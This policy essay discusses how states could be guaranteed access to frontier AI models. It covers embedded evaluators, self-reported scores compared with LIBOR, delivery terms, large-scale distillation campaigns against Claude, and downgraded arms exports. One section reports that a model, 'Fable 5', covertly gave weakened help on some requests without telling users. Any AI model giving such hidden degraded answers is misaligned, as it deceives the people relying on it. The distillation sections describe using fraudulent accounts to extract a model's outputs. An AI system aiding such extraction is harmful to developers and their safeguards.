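More disclosure would not necessarily provide better evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of people about their use of its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR could find these faults because it had a detailed report, while state officials reading a quarterly summary would not have the underlying data.

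### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping the promise.

Reuters reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees now have desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Outsiders had expected a worse result, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

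The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Even the evaluators' METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects are not allowed to see the team's work.

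Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it evaluates. A recipient would have even more reason to insist on that, because a contractor that depended on the supplier might hesitate to report a breach.

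OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Apollo will have six people there for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
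- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may do so, but the first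 phase falls well short of what Altman promised.

METR's team at Anthropic could probably find out whether the company was using a better model than it sold, and since when. But its job is to study risk, and Anthropic might consider the size of its lead a trade secret. A treaty would have to explicitly assign the evaluator to answer that question and give it the right to share the answer with the recipient. The recipient should also have a say in choosing the evaluator, since developers now make that choice.

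The amount of material is a further difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. Those researchers knew which incident they were investigating, whereas an evaluator looking for an undeclared model would have to search the whole company.

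### A score that OpenAI reports about itself

Soon after naming its assessors, OpenAI published a figure that developers usually keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. This number measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

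Log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

On a perplexity graph OpenAI shared, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. The graph includes an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so OpenAI has voluntarily shown part of the gap that a recipient would want to know.

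Perplexity, which Pachocki wants developers to use in setting shared limits on development, would work badly as the measure in an access guarantee. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Microsoft's AI chief, different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that other developers' figures are not available.

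The score also leaves out what a model gains after its first stage of training, including the ability to reason at length. OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, yet GPT-5.2 Pro's ECI is about 28 points higher than GPT-4's. A recipient that still had GPT-4 in December 2025 would have had almost no lag as measured by perplexity.

### What happened to LIBOR

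A self-reported score would give a supplier the same kind of temptation that banks once had with LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR determined the interest on hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of loans and other contracts. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. With 16 banks on the panel, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

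Suppose the banks' answers ranged from 2.00 to 2.15 percent in steps of 0.01, for an average of 2.075. If the bank at 2.10 answered 1.90 instead, the average would fall to about 2.066. That drop of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $220,000 over three months on a $10 billion contract.

Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to move them up or down to suit their bets. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low rates because high ones would have made it look troubled. American and British authorities fined it about $450 million in June 2012. Regulators then moved the market towards rates based on real transactions. The main American replacement, SOFR, is the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The last banks stopped submitting dollar LIBOR rates in June 2023.

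In AI, the closest thing to a transaction is a sale. A model that paying customers use has a known release date, and anyone can test it. This favours tying the guarantee to the public frontier rather than to a number the supplier reports about itself.

The comparison fails because banks borrow every day, but nobody sells an internal model, so sales can show only the public frontier. SOFR has a milder form of this problem because it excludes most of the bank default risk that LIBOR included. A supplier would also have more influence than any one bank had over LIBOR, because no panel of other suppliers would dilute a false report.

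In other ways, the AI problem is easier. LIBOR relied on banks' opinions about loans they might not take out, whereas a company's records show whether its staff used a model. A recipient also knows which way the supplier would want to mislead it, while LIBOR traders sometimes wanted a higher rate and sometimes a lower one.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Even with such supervision, regulators can learn of misconduct years before anyone is penalized for it. In April 2008, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not submitting honest rates for LIBOR, but the fine came four years later. An evaluator's report would protect a recipient only if the agreement required a specific response by a set deadline.

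### Terms that do not depend on the supplier's word

A recipient could accept a clock that starts at general release if the agreement also set a maximum time between deliveries. Let *L* be the usual delay after release and *M* the longest time allowed since the last delivery. Then:

Next delivery = the earlier of (release date + *L*) and (last delivery + *M*)

Suppose *L* is two months, *M* is six, and the recipient got its last model on 1 March. If the supplier releases a better one on 1 May, the recipient gets it on 1 July. If the supplier releases nothing, it still owes the recipient a better model by 1 September. To rule out trivial updates, the agreement could require a gain of at least four ECI points, a little over half of what the frontier normally gains in six months.

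The supplier might have no better model, or only one that it considers unsafe. An evaluator could check whether the supplier's staff have been using a model at least four points better for more than six months. If they have not, the supplier would get three more months to meet the deadline. A shelved model would not count if the staff had also stopped using it. The evaluator would reveal only the yes-or-no answer, and nothing about how the model works.

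A minimum score protects the recipient differently, because the recipient can test the model it receives without seeing any other. The parties could set the minimum at three ECI points above the best open-weight model. On 1 May 2026, that would have been 154.6, so GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, would have failed and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, would have passed. The minimum should never exceed the score of the best model on public sale. Otherwise, an unusually good open-weight release could immediately put the supplier in breach.

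Since open-weight releases might stop, the minimum could also rise by at least seven points a year, half the recent trend. A supplier would object that progress might slow down, but the evaluator's answer could excuse the supplier if that happened. If the frontier kept gaining 14 points a year, the allowed gap would still grow by seven points every year. The minimum is therefore a backup to the delivery deadline but a poor substitute for it.

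If the supplier missed a deadline or refused to let the evaluator answer, the recipient would need a remedy it could use without the supplier's help. Forcing the supplier to hand over an unsafe model would be reckless. Suspending the recipient's own promise not to build frontier models would be safer in the short run, and the supplier would still lose something. The recipient could then start training at once if it had enough chips, but otherwise it would first have to build a data centre.

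## Whether recipients could close the gap by distillation

A recipient that feared a broken agreement could prepare while it still had access. It could collect the supplied model's answers and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation. The supplier could not take that model back. American companies say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

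To distil a model, a developer writes many prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The developer discards bad answers, such as programs that don't run, and trains a second model, the student, to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. The student has usually already learned language from ordinary text, so it only has to learn how the teacher handles these tasks.

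The original distillation technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, trained a student model on the probabilities behind a teacher model's answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it chooses one. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 7 percent, and the student would learn from both figures. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't expose the information this requires. An API customer sees only "Canberra", so the student learns less from each answer.

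A teacher model can also grade a student model's work or write new tasks for the student to practise through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

Some abilities transfer much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with student models built on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and trained on R1's answers. AIME and MATH contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains PhD-level science questions.

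| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25 percent. Broad knowledge seems especially hard to fit into a small model. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do worse than their larger originals on tasks that require recalling many facts.

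Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how the student's size and the teacher's quality interact. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's error at predicting text, the same quantity as OpenAI's log-perplexity. Their formula is:

*L*<sub>student</sub> = *L*<sub>teacher</sub> + *m* × (*A* / *N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup>

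*L* is a model's error, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens on which it learns from the teacher. The bracketed term shrinks as *N* and *D* grow, so a huge student with unlimited text would approach its teacher's error. The multiplier *m* reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

*m* = *L*<sub>teacher</sub><sup>−*p*</sup> × (1 + (*L*<sub>teacher</sub> / (*q* × *L*<sub>alone</sub>))<sup>1/*r*</sup>)<sup>−*s* × *r*</sup>

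*L*<sub>alone</sub> is the error the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text. The other letters are positive constants the team fitted to its results.

A better teacher lowers the first term of the main formula but raises *m*. Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, then makes it worse, an effect called the capacity gap. A recipient with a small student might therefore gain nothing by learning from the newest model instead of one six months older. Under the formula, a student never outperforms its teacher, although some students did in the experiments.

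Distillation saved computing power only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a compute budget that rose with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training did at least as well. A recipient with guaranteed access would have an existing teacher, because the supplier has already paid for it. But the experiments used small models that learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula cannot predict how well a state could copy a frontier model through an API.

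### The extraction claims of 2026

In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Neither DeepSeek nor its owner, High-Flyer, immediately answered Reuters' questions about the memo, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

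Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

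The US government took up the complaint in April. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would give officials 180 days to identify the companies responsible, then publish a list of them and allow sanctions. The next day, the White House science office issued a memo describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo named no company. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

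The White House memo warned of products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. Even the memo did not say that the copies were as good as the originals. The copies lack the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese reply in May, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It does not deny that Chinese companies distil, but calls the practice normal and accuses the Americans of a double standard. It cites Stanford researchers, who trained their Alpaca model on outputs from OpenAI's models, and the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.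 The Cursor case is a poor parallel, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

### How much of the followers' progress it explains

Nobody appears to have measured how many months distillation cuts from China's lag. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company's work. Most of the evidence comes from companies that say they were victims, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

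Epoch AI comes closest to an estimate, suggesting that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of broad capability "several-fold". It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cannot make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Some of its evidence is indirect. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, although the smaller model probably had several times fewer parameters.

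If a tenfold gap in effective compute equals eight to ten months of progress, a threefold saving from distillation would reduce the lag to roughly four or five months, other things being equal. This is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, but the match is weak evidence because "several-fold" need not mean threefold and the companies differ in many other ways.

Those who consider distillation essential point to reasoning, which Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls the most expensive capability to build. The paper finds a deliberate effort in Chinese research to distil it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese companies secure gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI begins to speed up AI research. On this view, followers could stay only a few months behind indefinitely by distilling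 each new American model.

Several researchers think distillation gets too much credit. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student model an excellent start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. According to a forecast in the newsletter Interconnect, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies.

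Lambert's technical objection is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to make its own attempts at each task. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating them uses most of the computing power. He also warns that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a developer has to do its own research to learn which teachers' outputs help.

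Anthropic's own figures also suggest a limited effect, at least for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1 percent of the total, and Lambert thought they would make a negligible difference to its next model. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet on 1 May Moonshot had the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table. But these counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI's memo suggests that DeepSeek was more active elsewhere.

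MiniMax and Moonshot may have gained more. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two companies combined. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though he would not call it crucial.

The evidence best fits a moderate effect. Distillation probably shortens the lag, while the followers' own research and chips keep them close enough to use it. If the effect is large, American developers' tighter defences should eventually make the lag grow. But Chinese companies are also losing access to rented chips, so a longer lag would not by itself show that distillation has a large effect.

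### Learning from a model that is already old

Distillation adds its own delay to the guarantee's lag. If that lag is *L* months and the recipient needs *d* months to collect answers and train a student model, even a student that fully matched its teacher would be *L* + *d* months behind the frontier when it was ready. With a six-month lag and three months of work, that is nine months. By then the API would offer a newer model, so the recipient would always have access to something better than its own copy.

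A recipient could download a better model than its distilled copy, since the best open-weight models are only about four to six months behind the frontier. If it wanted to train a student model, it could use an open-weight model as the teacher. It could then read every output probability, which an API would hide, and the licence might well allow distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western developer has already lawfully distilled from Kimi this way, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit it.

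Distilling the supplied model therefore beats downloading a free one only if *L* + *d* is shorter than the open-weight lag. If distillation takes three months, the guaranteed lag would have to be under one to three months. A recipient that only retrained an existing model might need less time, so the guaranteed lag could be longer. It could also be longer if open-weight releases stopped, or in fields where open models are weak.

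A supplier offering a short lag still has reason to worry about distillation, because it weakens the main advantage of API access over handing out weights, which is that the supplier can cut it off. A recipient that broke the agreement would lose the supplied model but keep any student model it had trained on that model's outputs. The student would be worse than the supplied model and would soon be out of date, but it might be good enough for essential services.

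Training a model on another model's answers takes little computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters would need about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to learn from 400 billion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit and a tiny fraction of MacAskill's. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, buying that many tokens would cost about $1.4 million.

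A state that has given up frontier development could make a useful copy of a frontier model by distillation, but it would find it much harder to turn that copy into a programme that kept up with the frontier. It would need chips for reinforcement learning and experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) use much more computing power for these than for their final training runs. The state would also need experienced researchers, who might have left for countries where they could build frontier models.

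### What prevention costs honest users

Developers can hide the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which deprives distillers of some of the most valuable training material. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. But hiding reasoning also takes it away from academic researchers, whose early work on reasoning had built on Gemini's, and from officials who want to see how a model assessed a permit application.

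Monitoring can mistake ordinary government work for copying. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that target one narrow skill. A permit office that sent 50,000 applications with the same instructions would produce much the same pattern. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used those routes. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against giving customers easy access.

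Leicht expects fear of distillation to lead to more burdensome identity checks and more restrictive default access. Under a guarantee, the recipient's government could reduce that burden by registering its ministries and hospitals as high-volume users and telling the supplier what each one does. The supplier could then investigate unexpected traffic without blocking legitimate users such as a permit office.

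A contract can forbid the recipient from training on the model's outputs. API terms have included such bans for years, but Lambert knows of no action against any smaller developer that ignored them. A government would back a treaty ban, but a ban on all such training would also stop a hospital from using the supplied model's summaries to train a small model that runs on its own computers.

The parties could adopt a narrower ban that lets recipients distil freely into student models below a set size but requires permission for larger ones. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad capabilities. The White House memo itself acknowledges that distillation has legitimate uses, and IAPS notes that some AI companies already sell it as a service.

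Inspectors could also check how the recipient uses its chips, which an agreement to limit frontier training might require anyway. They would have trouble catching the copying, because it needs few chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 100 chips could finish the training run described above in about 26 days. Inspectors could more easily find the large-scale reinforcement learning that a recipient might use to improve the copy, because it needs far more chips.

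### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried a safeguard that weakened the model's help with some requests without telling the user. It disclosed this in the 319-page system card published with the model. Anthropic could weaken the help by altering the request, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to the model. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

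According to the original text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the hidden limits covered requests for help with developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic feared that such help would speed up competitors that might not have comparable safeguards. The safeguards against suspected distillation were visible. The Council on Foreign Relations instead describes the targets of the hidden limits as users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology.

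Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

Anthropic apologised within two days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to the older Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic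 warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

For a recipient, those extra false alarms are probably worth accepting. A ministry that sees a refusal can complain or use another model, but one that receives a deliberately weakened answer may act on it. The recipient's tests could also miss a limit that affects only one request in three thousand. A guarantee could require the supplier to disclose every limit and give a reason each time it applies one.

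It should also say which AI development the supplied model may help with. Under MacAskill's limit, a country could legally train a large fallback model of its own. But if the country's engineers asked Fable 5 for help with the training system, it would still pass their requests to Opus 4.8.

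## Downgraded weapons exports and Israel's qualitative military edge

Arms exporters have long had to decide how much capability to share with allies, as anyone guaranteeing access to AI would. An ally with a first-rate fighter jet is more useful, but more dangerous if it changes sides or lets a rival study the jet. Some exporters have deliberately sold allies weaker versions of their weapons. The United States has also kept missiles in storage until a buyer's rival had something similar, and it has a law meant to keep Israel better armed than its neighbours.

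### The export fighter that nobody ordered

President Jimmy Carter thought the international arms trade was out of control. According to the Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*, he ordered in May 1977 that the United States should not be the first to introduce an advanced weapon into a region where it would significantly raise the buyer's combat capability. The United States also would not promise a newly developed weapon to any buyer until American forces had it in service. Under this second rule, buyers' access lagged behind the supplier's own first use.

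Under the directive, only treaty allies could buy weapons that companies had developed solely for export. Carter went further in public and said he would not permit such development at all, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jimmy Carter Administration*. He exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand from the controls "as appropriate", promised to honour America's responsibilities for Israel's security, and kept the power to approve exceptions himself.

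The policy was awkward for Northrop, which made the F-5, a cheap and reliable fighter popular with countries that had small defence budgets. Kelly (1986), in *The Export Fighter Program*, reports that Northrop and its licensees had built about 2,300 F-5s. Northrop expected other countries to need another 2,500 to 3,000 fighters over 15 years to match the Soviet MiG-21 and MiG-23. Its next aircraft had a new engine and new electronics, but Carter's rules restricted new weapons, so Northrop called it the F-5G, as if it were another version of the F-5.

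Meanwhile, Carter kept approving exceptions. He let Israel buy F-15s and F-16s, the newest American fighters, and let Egypt buy F-16s. To discourage more such requests, his administration announced that it would allow an "intermediate" export fighter after all. Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X* dates the announcement to 4 January 1980. The F-X, as officials called the fighter, had to fall between the F-5E and front-line American fighters in cost and performance. Its short range would make it better for defence than attack, and the buyer would not be able to upgrade it easily without American approval. The government did not guarantee any orders.

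The F-5G already met these conditions. General Dynamics, which made the F-16, offered a competitor, the F-16/79. This version replaced the F-16's modern engine with the J79, which was older, heavier and less powerful.

Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's policy on 8 July 1981, eighteen months after the F-X announcement. According to the Reagan Library (1981), he argued that the United States "cannot defend the free world's interests alone" and had to strengthen its friends. That autumn, his administration agreed to sell Pakistan 40 standard F-16s. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this an exception for a country facing an extraordinary threat, and wanted every other country outside NATO to buy the F-X.

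Other buyers wanted the exception too. Jordan turned down the F-5G in April 1982 and asked for F-16s. "We have to look for quality rather than quantity," an official at its embassy said. Venezuela test-flew the F-16/79 and then asked for the standard F-16. By 1986, the US government had cleared the two export fighters for sale to 42 countries, but none had placed a firm order.

Northrop renamed its aircraft the F-20 Tigershark and offered it to the US Air Force for $15 million per plane, compared with $19 million for an F-16. An American order would have shown foreign buyers that the F-20 was not second-rate. The Air Force chose a version of the F-16 in October 1986, and Northrop cancelled the F-20 after spending more than $1 billion of its own money.

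### Why the F-20 failed

Kelly, an Air Force colonel who had managed arms sales, blames the change of policy first. He also thinks buyers distrusted an aircraft the Americans did not fly, and that each F-16 sold to one country made its neighbours want F-16s. He suspects that General Dynamics used the F-16/79 mainly to steer customers towards the F-16, but admits he has no direct evidence.

The F-20's failure is weaker evidence against downgraded exports than it first appears. Northrop was counting on Taiwan to place the first large order, for about 150 aircraft, and Taiwan at one point considered 160, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Reassessing the Decision to Withhold Sale of the F-20 Fighter to Taiwan* (2018). Reagan refused the sale to improve relations with Beijing. Two of the three prototypes also crashed, in 1984 and 1985, killing their pilots. The F-16/79 is a better test because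 it differed from the standard F-16 mainly in its engine, and Venezuela flew it before asking for the standard version.

A recipient of AI access would probably make the same comparison. A government might accept a four-month lag if every recipient had one, but find the same lag humiliating if its neighbour waited only a month. An equal-treatment clause could prevent this by giving every recipient the shortest lag that the supplier grants to any of them. The supplier would probably resist such a clause, because it could no longer reward a favoured ally with a shorter lag without giving everyone else the same.

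Foreign buyers can more easily accept limits that also apply in the seller's home market, as Fable 5's did, because they have no reason to see the product as an export version.

The F-X also depended on a policy that lasted only eighteen months. Northrop could at least have delivered any aircraft it had already built for a buyer, but a state that had stopped its own AI development because of one president's promise would have much more to lose if the next president reversed it.

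### Soviet export versions

The Soviet Union sold weaker versions of its weapons even to its treaty allies. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany used the T-72M, an export model of the Soviet T-72 tank. The early T-72M had a turret of plain cast steel, while the turret of the Soviet army's T-72A had a composite filling that gave better protection. Moscow also sold Arab states the MiG-23MS, which had the weaker radar of the older MiG-21 and could not fire the medium-range missiles of the Soviet version.

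Iraq used T-72Ms and the somewhat better T-72M1s against American forces in 1991. Much of their ammunition was a type the Soviet army had already replaced. American crews reported that T-72 shells hit the front of their M1A1 tanks and did little damage, while the Americans destroyed many Iraqi tanks.

The downgrade was only part of the reason the Iraqi tanks lost. The American crews were much better trained, they had thermal sights that let them see further through smoke and darkness, and their air force had been bombing the Iraqis for weeks. Soviet-standard T-72s would probably have lost as well. But foreign buyers saw burning T-72s on television, and few could tell how much to blame the design, the export version or the crews. In 1992 Russia gave its next version of the T-72 a new name, the T-90, and historians often attribute this partly to the damage to the T-72's reputation.

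A supplier that sells a weakened product under the original's name risks damaging the original's reputation if the weaker product fails. An AI developer that quietly gave recipients a weaker version of its flagship model would have the same problem if a ministry's system failed in public.

It is harder to show that downgrading drove buyers away. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, partly because Moscow had withheld weapons he wanted, and Egypt later moved to American suppliers. But Sadat also resented Soviet influence over his army and wanted American help in recovering the Sinai. India built T-72M1s under licence and still ordered T-90s in 2001. Its factories and crews were used to Soviet designs, and changing suppliers would have been expensive. A ministry that has built its software around one developer's API would have a similar reason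 to stay, even if it no longer trusted the developer.

### Missiles that waited for a rival

In September 2000, the Clinton administration announced the sale of 200 AIM-120C missiles to Taiwan for $150 million. The missile, known as AMRAAM, has its own radar, so a pilot can fire it from beyond visual range and turn away while it finds the target. The United States would store the missiles outside Taiwan until China acquired an equivalent.

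The condition followed the same reasoning as Carter's rule against being the first to bring an advanced weapon into a region. Taiwan accepted the condition even though it was one of America's best customers. Between 1992 and 1999, Taiwan received more arms than any developing country except Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

The most likely equivalent was Russia's R-77 missile. In the summer of 2002, the press reported that Chinese fighters had test-fired it. The United States then agreed to release Taiwan's missiles, and accounts usually date the first deliveries to 2003.

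This lag ended with an event instead of on a set date. That suited a supplier that wanted to avoid starting an arms race, but it had serious drawbacks for Taiwan. Taiwan could have waited indefinitely if China had never bought the R-77, and would have been behind without knowing it if China had bought the missile secretly. Even after both governments knew, the missiles still had to reach Taiwan, which might have been impossible during a blockade. The supplier also decided when China had met the condition.

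Shipping would be no problem with a hosted AI model, because the developer could switch on access within minutes. Choosing the event that triggers release would be harder. If a supplier released each model to recipients only once a freely downloadable model matched it, the guarantee would never give them a better model than they could download themselves. Using a Chinese model as the trigger would help little, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

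The event would also come too late for cyber defence. Taiwan could tolerate getting the missiles at the same time as China because its air force needed them to avoid being outmatched, but a bank's defenders need a head start on attackers.

An event is more useful for shortening a lag than for setting one. With a fixed maximum of *L* months:

Recipient's access date = the earlier of (public release + *L*) and (date a rival's model matches it)

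If *L* is five months and a model goes on sale on 1 January, the recipient gets it by 1 June. If a rival matches it on 1 April, the recipient gets it then. The rule for satellite images of Israel similarly loosens when foreign companies sell sharper images, but it has no deadline.

### Israel's qualitative military edge

The lags and limits described so far mostly protected the supplier's own lead, or a balance between the buyer and its enemy. American law also protects the lead of a third country, Israel. According to Sherman's *How a Saudi F-35 deal could impinge on Israel’s strategic edge*, the idea that Israel should have better weapons than its neighbours took shape after the 1973 war, when the United States was arming more countries in the region.

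Congress put this "qualitative military edge" into law in 2008. The statute defines it as Israel's ability "to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from a state, a possible coalition of states or a non-state actor, while suffering minimal damage and casualties. Israel must be able to do this with sufficient quantities of superior weapons, intelligence and command systems.

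The law requires the president to assess Israel's edge continually and report on it to Congress. The reports were due every four years until 2014, when Congress changed that to every two. When the administration formally notifies Congress of a major sale to another Middle Eastern country, it must also determine that the sale will not harm Israel's edge.

Unlike a lag clause, the law sets no minimum length in years for Israel's lead, and the president, who proposes the sales, also judges whether they are harmless. When the State Department approved F-35s for Saudi Arabia in September 2026, it declared that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region". The DSCA (2026), the Pentagon agency that handles foreign arms sales, had used the same sentence in February about maintenance and training for Saudi F-15s. The required assessment may be much more careful, but outsiders can't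 tell from public notices that use the same sentence for such different sales.

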